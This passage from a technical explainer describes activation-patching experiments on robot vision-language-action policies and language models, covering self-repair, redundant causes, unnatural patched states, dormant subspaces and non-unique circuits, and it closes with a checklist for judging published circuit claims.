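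The action expert starts from random noise and turns it into a movement over several steps, a method called flow matching. *Finetuning Vision-Language-Action Models Requires Fewer Layers Than You Think* (2026) gives the path from noise to movement as

**a**ₜ = (1 − *t*)**ε** + *t***a**,

where **ε** is the noise, **a** is the finished movement and *t* runs from 0 to 1. At each step, the network predicts the direction **a** − **ε**, and the policy goes a little further along it. π0.5 takes ten steps.

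The action expert reads from the backbone at many layers, through 18 connections in π0.5 and 36 in MolmoBot, another of the three policies in the study. A researcher can therefore patch the backbone's residual stream and let everything after it recompute, or patch only what passes along one connection and leave the backbone unchanged.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) had already found groups of neurons associated with words such as "fast" and "slow". In simulation, activating the "fast" groups moved the robot's gripper about 28% farther on average than activating the "slow" ones. Those neurons can influence speed, but the experiment wasn't designed to find how a policy picks its target.

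### Three comparisons for three variables

Suppose an apple is on the left, a banana is on the right, and the instruction is to pick up the apple. The donor run has the same table, but the instruction is to pick up the banana. If a swap sends the arm to the right, it may have transferred either "banana" or "right". This pair can't distinguish them because the requested object and its location change together.

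Swann and colleagues therefore distinguish three variables: what is where on the table, which object the user wants, and where to reach. The first two determine the third. They then combine changes of instruction and layout in three ways, always with the apple-on-the-left run as the recipient in this example:

- **A:** The donor's instruction is for the banana, and the objects have exchanged places. The banana is now on the left, so both runs reach left.
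- **B:** The donor's instruction is for the banana, and the objects stay where they were. The donor run reaches right.
- **C:** The donor's instruction is still for the apple, but the objects have exchanged places. The donor run reaches right.

Each variable leads to a different set of predictions for where the patched recipient will reach:

| What the swap transfers | A: new request, new layout | B: new request, same layout | C: same request, new layout |
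|---|---|---|---|
| What is where | right | left | right |
| Which object | right | right | left |
| Where to reach | left | right | right |

In A, for example, transferring "banana" sends the arm right, because the banana is on the right of the recipient's table. Transferring the donor's layout also sends it right, because the apple is on the right in the donor's scene. Transferring the place to reach doesn't change the reach. No single comparison identifies a variable, but each variable leaves the reach unchanged in exactly one comparison.

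### Measuring a change of course

A continuous movement has no logit difference. Swann and colleagues instead compare the patched trajectory with a reference, the one the policy produces on the recipient's own table when the instruction is for the other object. Their measure, *E*, projects the shift caused by the swap onto the shift caused by changing the instruction:

*E* = (patched − original) · (reference − original) / |reference − original|²

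A value of 0 means that the swap didn't move the reach towards the other object, and 1 means that it moved it as far as a new instruction would. Suppose the original reach ends 10 cm left of centre, the reference ends 10 cm right of centre, and the patched reach ends 4 cm right of centre and 6 cm farther forward. The patched shift is 14 cm sideways out of a possible 20, so *E* = 0.7. (The real calculation uses whole trajectories instead of end points.)

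The reference has to come from a third run. In comparison A, the robot reaches for the same place in the donor and recipient runs, so the usual normalised recovery would divide by the gap between them, which is close to zero.

The 6 cm of forward movement doesn't count towards *E*, so the measure can miss a swap that sends the arm somewhere else entirely. As a check, Swann and colleagues measured total displacement in millimetres, and the same connections stood out. An average *E* of 0.5 is ambiguous because the arm might go to each object half the time or to the empty table between them every time.

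The starting noise also has to match, for the same reason that played-out runs should share their random numbers. Swann and colleagues give the runs they compare the same noise and repeat each comparison with eight noise seeds. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, show how much can go wrong otherwise. If a swap makes the action expert follow the donor's directions at every step, the steps together add **a**_donor − **ε**_donor to whatever noise the recipient started from. The result is

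**a**_donor + (**ε**_recipient − **ε**_donor),

which is the donor's movement plus leftover noise. In two tests, this left errors of 2.18 and 3.73 in an action whose own size was 1.03. With matching noise, the donor's action came out exactly.

### A policy that ignores the new instruction

The measure also assumes that changing the instruction changes the movement, but often it doesn't. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested four policies in familiar simulated scenes by changing the instruction to name a different visible object. In 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, depending on the policy, the arm still reached for the object in the original instruction. On a real robot, π0.5 did so in 80.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7, a policy from Nvidia, in 94.2%. Training data often pairs each scene with one task, so a policy can learn to infer the task from the scene.

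For such a policy, most type B pairs would fail to flip the action, which is required, and *E* would be as unreliable as normalised recovery is when the gap is small.

A policy that ignores a request may still use language in other cases. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on tasks in which the object varies from scene to scene, and from 98.0% to 11.7% on tasks that set different goals in a shared scene. Scenes that allow several tasks are therefore better for studying how an instruction selects an action.

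### From object to place

Swann and colleagues used 13 pairs of household objects, each in two layouts. This gave 52 donor–recipient pairs for each comparison, or 156 in all. They ran about 775,000 swaps, using eight noise seeds, three models (π0.5, MolmoBot and MolmoAct2), and many layers and positions.

Swapping the image positions in the early layers redirected the reach in A and C, as expected if those positions hold the layout. The redirection was nearly complete for the camera each model relies on most, which is the outside view in MolmoAct2 and the wrist view in the other two. Swapping the noun in the early layers redirected the reach in A and B, as expected if the noun carries the choice of object. The recipient then reached for the donor's object where that object sat on the recipient's own table.

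In later layers, the text positions held the location to reach for. The clearest evidence comes from C, where the two instructions are identical. Swapping the text input at the first layer could have no effect there, so when swapping the text positions at a later layer redirects the arm, those positions must have taken in information about the scene. In MolmoAct2, swapping only four tokens at layer 18 kept 89% of the effect of swapping all the text. They were the noun, the full stop after the instruction, the next word, "The", and a "the" in a later phrase about the robot's state. Three of the four have no meaning related to the object, and patching only the noun would have missed much of the information.

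The models differ in whether image positions can also hold the target's location. In MolmoBot and MolmoAct2, the images come before the instruction and their positions can't attend to it. Since the images in B are the same, swapping the activations at those positions has no effect, which is a useful check on the code. In π0.5, image positions can attend to the instruction, and swapping their activations in the middle layers redirects the arm even though the images are identical.

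The action expert appears to receive the place. In B and C, the effect of patching single connections was concentrated in a band of one to three middle-to-late layers in each model. Patching a single connection in MolmoBot recovered over half of the effect. In A, no single connection or group of three neighbours produced an average shift larger than 0.022 in any model.

The near-zero result in A could also mean that the connections carry both the requested object and the layout, and that the action expert combines them. Swapping both would then give the action expert the request for the banana along with the donor's layout, where the banana is on the left, so the arm would still reach left. Swann and colleagues tested this by swapping only the image positions, only the noun or only the text in the backbone at those layers. If the object and the layout were still separate, one of these partial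 swaps should have sent the arm right. None shifted the reach by more than 0.05 in A, whereas swaps at the same layers shifted it by 0.42 to 0.88 in B and C.

"Place" is still ambiguous here. The activations might hold a coordinate or a plan for moving the arm to one side, and with only two possible locations, we can't tell which from the swaps. There are also routes outside the band. When Swann and colleagues patched every connection except the strongest ones, the effect fell substantially but remained noticeable.

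### When gradients give the wrong answer

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi tested whether gradient estimates can replace exact swaps inside the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They altered instructions by substituting synonyms, substituting more general words, reversing directions, naming objects absent from the scene, or deleting the text. They estimated each layer's effect with attribution patching, then checked some layers with exact swaps.

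The correlation between the estimates and the exact effects was 0.946 for GR00T but 0.089 for π0.5, which is indistinguishable from no relationship. In the worst errors, the estimates had the wrong sign. At four layers of π0.5, they were slightly positive, between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the exact swaps had clearly negative effects. Leaving out the estimates with the wrong sign raised the correlation only to 0.097. The likely cause is that the output responds nonlinearly to the activations, as in the example of a score that levels off, but the two policies differ in too many ways to say which feature of π0.5 is responsible.

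The scores in this study also differ from *E* because Wulff and Cangelosi measured the policy's prediction error against the original demonstration. If "left plate" becomes "right plate" in the instruction, a higher error shows that the prediction moved away from the demonstration, but not that the arm would go to the plate on the right. Naming an absent object had little effect, and in GR00T the effect was about the same as using a synonym. This fits the finding that many policies take their target from the scene.

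Wulff and Cangelosi found strong effects in the early layers of π0.5's action expert, whereas Swann and colleagues identified a band around layers 14 to 16. The results don't necessarily conflict. Wulff and Cangelosi patched the action expert's own residual stream after changes that included reversed directions and missing text. Swann and colleagues patched what the backbone supplies, after changes to a visible target.

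### Retraining with three connections

If a few connections carry all the information the action expert uses, a policy with only those connections should work about as well as the full one. Swann and colleagues built such policies and ran each on the same 3,000 simulated pick-and-place episodes.

| MolmoBot policy | Training | Success |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 connections | full recipe | 46.9% |
| Layers 23–25 only | full recipe | 46.7% |
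| Layer 24 only | adapted from the finished policy | 44.5% |
| Layer 12 only | adapted from the finished policy | 17.8% |

Keeping only 3 of the 36 connections barely lowered the success rate and reduced computation by a third. But this result alone is weak evidence about where the original policy gets its information, because training can teach a network to use whatever route remains. In *Drop-Then-Recovery*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed all but the first and last of the 18 language blocks in π0.5 and retrained it. The retrained model succeeded in 91.0% of simulated episodes, compared with 91.7% for the full model. They distinguish a block's importance, which is how much performance falls when the block is removed, from its recoverability, which is how well the rest of the network can learn to do without it.

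Removing parts of a policy can even improve it for unrelated reasons. *Finetuning Vision-Language-Action Models Requires Fewer Layers Than You Think* reports that removing redundant layers raised the success rate from 77.7% to 84.6% when only a tenth of the usual training data was used, probably because a smaller model overfits less.

The layer-12 control is therefore the most informative part of the test. The fair comparison is with the layer-24 policy, which also kept one connection and went through the same adaptation. The three-connection policy had the full training recipe, so it differs from the layer-12 policy in both training and number of connections. The gap of 26.7 percentage points between the layer-12 and layer-24 policies shows that the choice of connection matters even after retraining. This fits the swap results, which showed that the place to reach isn't ready until later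 layers. But the layer-12 control can't show whether layer 24 is special or merely deep enough. Testing a policy that reads only from a layer well after 24 would help settle that.

Swann and colleagues also retrained π0.5 to read only from layers 14 to 16 and tested it on a real robot. It succeeded in 67 of 100 trials, compared with 64 for the full version. With so few trials, the true difference could still be ten points in either direction.

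The swaps cover only the first moment of an episode, when both objects are visible and the arm is in its starting pose, so they may miss computation that matters for grasping or placing. Swann and colleagues point out that the restricted policies still complete whole tasks, which would be unlikely if later phases needed other connections. This is reasonable evidence that the kept connections can support grasping and placing, but the restricted policies were retrained and may have learned to send information through those connections that the original policy sent elsewhere.

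### Injecting another task's activations

Grant and colleagues ran their swaps over whole episodes. They recorded activations while a policy performed one task, the donor, then inserted them at every step while the policy was in another task's scene. With π0.5, the arm followed the donor task's movement in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. A real arm performed the donor task in all 26 trials when the swap ran in one direction and in 18 of 26 when it ran in the other. Random activations of the same size produced the donor task in 1 of 48 trials.

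Grant and colleagues then moved the donor task's object by 10 to 15 cm. With the injected activations, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials. They conclude that the policy stores movements tied to fixed coordinates in the workspace.

The swaps are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they appear from the numbers. They replaced the outputs of layers 16 and 17, the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. No later step depends on the current scene, so the swap in effect replays recorded actions, which can't adjust to an object that has moved. Without the swap, the policy did reach for the moved object.

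The results for other policies depend heavily on the measure. The score is the percentage of cases in which the actions point more in the donor task's direction than the recipient's, so an arm moving at random should score about 50%. GR00T N1.5 scored 57.0% when Grant and colleagues compared the action commands, but 6.7% when they compared the gripper's velocity. X-VLA scored 99.8% when they excluded near-ties and 52.8% when they included them.

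Another experiment in the same study gives more evidence about the choice of task. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then restored the backbone's activations at those positions. π0.5 completed the intended task in 12 of 150 episodes with the filler, 137 with the restored activations and 139 with the real instruction. Adding a single direction at layer 2 produced 113 successes, compared with 6 for a random direction and 2 for a direction from another task. Many layers still ran after this edit, and the policy still had to find the object and carry out the movement.

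The success of such an early edit is consistent with the results of the early noun swaps. Each experiment also tests something the other doesn't. Restoring the instruction's activations works over whole episodes, but it supplies a goal where there was none. In comparison B, the swapped noun has to override an instruction for another object, but the test ends with the first predicted movement.

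## How the method misleads, and the checks that show it

When researchers removed most of a robot policy's connections and retrained it, the policy learned to work without them. A network can also compensate within a single run, without retraining. If a researcher disturbs one component, later components adjust, and the action may hardly change. The disturbed component then looks unimportant, even though the intact network relies on it. This is one of several ways that even careful activation patching can mislead. Most measurements of these failures come from language models, because few studies have looked for them in agents.

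### Components that compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model as it recalled facts. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They then compared the drop in the answer's logit with the layer's direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to that logit. At the middle layers, later components restored about 70% of the loss. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before, and the rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's logit but lowered it less once it had already fallen.

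Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads on ordinary text. They suggest that 30% of it may come from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the network computes its logits. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the rescaling enlarges what is left. A head can therefore look partly replaceable even if no component comes after it.

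The best-known case is the name movers in GPT-2 small. Removing the three main ones barely lowers the logit difference. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that removing those three together with their eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest. In the larger GPT-2 XL, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that removing ten heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair, 0.51 of it from other heads and MLPs that increased their support for the answer.

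When other components compensate for a removed one, the logit falls by less than the removed component was contributing. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, other components have made up the remaining 0.3. A researcher can look for them by removing the known components and checking which others then have a larger effect. When Gong, Lu and colleagues ranked GPT-2's heads this way, the ranking separated the eight backups from the other heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best ranking based on the intact network scored 0.665. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, as a control, the score dropped to 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

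Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that anything switches on. In their account, the supposed backup was already working against the main component in the intact network, and removing the main component only reduces that opposition. They tested this on models judging whether statements were true, by turning down the main component's signal in steps. Let λ be the strength of the signal: 1 in the clean run, 0 when it carries no information about the answer, and −1 when it indicates the opposite answer. The contribution of a later component *r* was close to a straight line,

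*E*ᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ,

where ownᵣ is what *r* contributes without the signal and γᵣ is how strongly it follows the signal. A component that waits for a failure would instead stay flat and then rise. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning that the component opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths left out of the fit, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91. The researchers chose components that write words such as "true" and "false", so these proportions may not hold elsewhere.

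This dispute affects what belongs in a circuit, because a component that opposes the signal in every run is part of how the intact network works, while a true reserve matters only after damage. Opposition seems common. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer's output partly cancels the previous layer's, even in ordinary runs. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so it may be a poor guide to how newer models respond to a swap.

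Even in GPT-2, some heads labeled "backups" may not be backups. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the four backups that behave most like name movers and found that three had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. The paper disabled heads by swapping in values from another sentence, whereas Gong, Lu and colleagues set them to zero, so the choice of method may partly determine which heads appear to act as backups.

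### Causes that single swaps miss

Mueller argues that the logic of counterfactual tests has two gaps. Suppose two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would break it. The bottle would have broken without the first throw and also without the second, so neither counts as a cause when tested alone. The toy agent in which either of two heads is enough has the same structure. A backup is easier to find than simultaneous causes, because a researcher can find the main component, remove it and search again, whereas testing simultaneous causes one at a time finds nothing to remove.

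Mueller recommends both activating a component where it is normally inactive (denoising) and removing it where it is active (noising). The two can give very different results. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that denoising name-mover head 9.9 raised the logit difference by 2.575, while noising it lowered the difference by only 0.294. They call the noising effect minus the denoising effect the interaction, which here is −2.281. A negative interaction suggests that other components compensate when the head is removed, and a positive one suggests that the head depends on other components. The heads that detect the repeated name have positive interactions. Denoising them one at a time has almost no effect, so a study that used only denoising would miss them.

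The interaction shrinks when the two inputs are very similar. For pairs that differ only in whether a noun is singular or plural, noising and denoising ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically (correlation 0.996). When the corrupted sentence had three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Some benchmarks use small transformers compiled from written programs, and in 99 of 129 such programs the interaction was zero everywhere. A search method can therefore do well on these benchmarks without handling redundancy.

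Swapping in both directions doesn't find every redundant cause. Suppose an agent turns left if at least two of three heads detect cheese on the left. Noising one head leaves two, so the agent still turns left. Denoising one head supplies only one, so the agent still turns right. All three heads score 0 in both directions, and only swapping two heads at a time reveals them. The chess network has 360 heads, which make 64,620 pairs and about 7.7 million sets of three. Mueller concedes that causes in neural networks usually add up, so each has some visible effect. Mueller also concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous causes in a large language model.

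The other gap he identifies concerns chains of causes. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but the boulder didn't cause the survival, because the hiker would have lived without it. Likewise, a component in an agent might detect an obstacle and trigger a detour that still ends at the cheese. Swapping that component would strongly affect later ones without changing whether the agent arrives. Arrows from A to B and from B to C in a circuit diagram therefore don't establish that A affects C.

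A researcher can find such components by scoring an intermediate part of the network instead of the output. Mueller did this for a small language model that continues numbered lists, whose published circuit included a sequence-detecting feature with nothing feeding into it. He scored that feature's activity and found the chain of features that produces it. Early features detect single numbers, later ones detect runs of numbers, and still later ones detect increasing runs. Including every such link would make a circuit unreadable, so he suggests keeping those that hold up across varied inputs.

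### States the network never reaches

A swap mixes activations from two runs, and the mixture may be one that no input produces. Suppose an agent's activations on real inputs fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the horizontal coordinate from (1, 0) and the vertical coordinate from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this eventually happens for almost any shape, and they measured it in real models after three common kinds of intervention.

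Leaving the natural range is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but harmful if it activates a component that is normally inactive. In their example, a small network has inputs *x*₁ to *x*₄ and a unit that outputs *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₃ − *x*₄ when this is positive and 0 otherwise. Class A consists of (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B of (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit outputs 0 for all four. Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first member of B gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now outputs 0.5, and this alone changes the network's answer to A. Because the unit plays no part in recognising real members of A, the intervention looks successful but doesn't show how the network recognises A.

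An obvious precaution is to measure how far the patched state is from natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, does this with Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each activation usually varies. It flags a patch as harmful if the patched state is unusual and the effect is large.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) show that an intervention's distance from natural states is a poor guide to whether its success is misleading. They planted extra pathways in four language models. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could activate when an intervention pushed the network out of its normal range. Switching the pathways off showed which interventions had succeeded only because of them. Distance to the nearest natural states identified those interventions with scores between 0.20 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance,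 and Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.28 and 0.82 across models and tasks. The misleading successes were often closer to natural states than the genuine ones.

Their own test records the activation range of each later MLP neuron in ordinary runs that give the same answer, then forces the neurons back into those ranges after the swap and measures how much of the decision disappears. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway drove neurons outside their ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Some variants did better, but none was reliable everywhere.

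The results for unmodified models are mostly reassuring. No successful swap of a whole residual stream relied on neurons outside their normal ranges, and for the other standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successful cases did. But the same check caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed within range, so it would have missed most naturally occurring cases of that kind. Liu and Chen also worked with short sentences and one position at a time. Swapping part of an agent's camera image may be riskier, because it can create a scene with two pieces of cheese.

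### Dormant pathways

The risk is greater when a researcher swaps only one direction in a component's activations. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes how such a swap can succeed at a place the network doesn't use. The direction combines a part that varies with the input but has no effect on the output with a part that can affect the output but never varies.

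Suppose the first unit of an MLP in the maze agent is +1 when the cheese is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second unit is always 0, but setting it to 1 would add 8 to the logit difference. The path that determines the agent's action bypasses this MLP and sets the logit difference to +4 or −4.

| Swap into the cheese-right maze | First unit | Second unit | Logit difference |
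|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 | −4 |
| Whole MLP | +1 | 0 | −4 |
| Only the direction (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | +4 |

The donor and recipient differ along the direction (1, 1) because of the first unit. The swap spreads that difference equally over both units, which turns on the second one. Recovery is a perfect 1, although the MLP has no role in the decision.

A patching result may be misleading if patching part of a component has a larger effect than patching the whole. This isn't conclusive, since the rest of the component might oppose the part. A further check is to split the patched direction and see whether the part that affects the output varies on ordinary inputs. The tool-call vector passes the first check, because swapping the entire state at that layer also restored every call.

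In a 2024 reply to Makelov and colleagues, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues questioned how often such cases arise in practice. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), they also argued that a direction that predicts and controls behaviour is useful even if it misrepresents the mechanism. That is a fair defence of steering a model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how an agent ordinarily decides.

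Liu and Chen tested distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until swapping along it produces the desired answers. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of its successes ran through the planted pathways whenever those pathways pushed neurons out of range. An optimiser will evidently take such a shortcut if one exists. In an unmodified 6.9-billion-parameter model, none of the search's 2,232 successes looked suspicious, even though Liu and Chen made it avoid some of the directions most likely to carry the real signal. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a verb-agreement task looked suspicious. By this check, the shortcuts seem uncommon in the models tested, but a direction found by training still deserves more suspicion than a direct swap of recorded activations.

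### What replaces the rest of the network

A faithfulness score depends on what replaces the components outside the circuit, as Miller and colleagues pointed out in 2024. Two tests of the 26-head names circuit in GPT-2 small show how large the effect can be. Wang and colleagues used averages as replacements, and the logit difference fell by 0.46. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues used values from one sentence with unrelated names at a time, and it fell by 1.44. Their test kept the 26 heads intact at every position, whereas the original kept each head only at chosen positions. The logit difference fell about three times as much even though more of the network was left in place, so the replacement values are the most likely explanation.

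In the same experiments, corrupting the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Corrupting the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44 when the circuit was intact and raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was corrupted. Those heads therefore help the correct answer in the first case and hurt it in the second, so no single number can describe their contribution.

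The choice of pair also affects which heads seem to belong to the circuit. When noising uses the unrelated-names sentence, head 5.5, which helps detect the repeated name, ranks second among all 144 heads. When the corrupted sentence only swaps the two names, head 5.5 is no longer in the top 26, presumably because both sentences then contain a repeated name.

A paper that reports one faithfulness score should specify exactly what replaced the activations outside the circuit, and at which positions. Reporting scores for at least two kinds of replacement is better. If a circuit scores well when the replacements are average activations but badly when they are swapped in from other inputs, the components outside it probably matter in some situations.

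### Several circuits that pass the same tests

Even a perfect and stable score doesn't show that a circuit is the only good one. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its answers perfectly. On average, they could label the units of each circuit with logic gates in about 536 consistent ways.

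The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, though training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

These tests were lenient. A circuit passed if it gave the right answers with everything else deleted, even if its logits differed from the network's or it responded differently to swaps. Stricter criteria would probably eliminate many of the 85 circuits. Méloux and colleagues also ran a swap-based test, matching the network to candidate algorithms, and found 159 perfect matches covering two different algorithms. All of these networks are tiny, but search methods also return different circuits for the same task in language models.

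When several explanations fit, one response is to accept each one that predicts and controls the behaviour. For agents, this is risky if the explanations predict different actions in new situations. Two circuits might both account for every left turn in the test mazes, even though one relies on the cheese's colour and the other on its shape. Repeating the search with different samples and methods shows whether there are rival circuits. The next step is to find an input on which they predict different actions, such as a maze with blue cheese.

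### Averages that hide different mechanisms

Suppose head A carries the maze agent's decision when the cheese is near, and head B carries it when the cheese is far away. If half the pairs use near cheese and half use far cheese, each head's average recovery is 0.5. The averages would be the same in a second agent where each head carries half of the decision in every maze. We can distinguish the two agents by checking the scores for individual pairs, which are all 0 or 1 in the first agent and all 0.5 in the second.

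A component's role can vary widely between inputs. Rushing and Nanda found that compensation for a single head ranged from far less than its direct effect to more than all of it, depending on the token. The list-continuing behaviour that Mueller examined combined two mechanisms, one that continues sequences and one that copies from earlier in the prompt, although it looked like a single ability. In the chess network, the most important head mattered mainly in one type of puzzle.

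Plotting the score of every pair takes no extra forward passes. If the scores form clusters, researchers can look for what the pairs in each cluster share and search for a circuit within each cluster. With enough attempts, they can always find a grouping that fits by chance, so they need to test the grouping on new pairs.

### A checklist for published claims

*From Approximation to Emergence* counts the evidence for a circuit as strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples. For an agent, a reader can look for seven checks:

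| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs | Components that fit accidents of the pairs used in the search | Dormant pathways, which also work on new pairs |
| Unrelated donors | Swaps that change the action only by disrupting the network, which the Tic-Tac-Toe control made unlikely | Unnatural states that arise only with a matched donor |
| Size-matched random components | Scores that almost any set would reach, as with the tool-call core | Other circuits that are equally good |
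| Both directions of swap | Many backups and pairs of interchangeable components | Redundancy among three or more components |
| A second kind of pair | Variables that changed together, components that the first pair cancelled, and unstable faithfulness scores | Anything that both kinds of pair hold fixed |
| Exact checks of approximated effects | Wrong gradient estimates, as in the robot policy π0.5 | Every weakness of exact swaps |
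| Behaviour in play | Effects that fade or grow over an episode | Which internal route produced the change |

Playing out the episode also shows whether a mechanism decides the action or only influences the action's score. Look-ahead only influenced the score in the chess puzzles where the network found the solution in its middle layers but lost it in later layers.

The seven checks can miss a dormant pathway or an average over different mechanisms. A paper that makes a claim about a single direction should therefore also report the result of swapping the whole component, and one that reports an average should also give the scores for separate situations.

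Three failures can survive all of these checks. Activations within their normal ranges may combine into a state that the network never reaches, and none of the tests that Liu and Chen tried detects this reliably. A decision may have more interchangeable causes than anyone can search. Two incompatible circuits may also both pass every check, and then the evidence gives no reason to prefer the one that the researchers found first.
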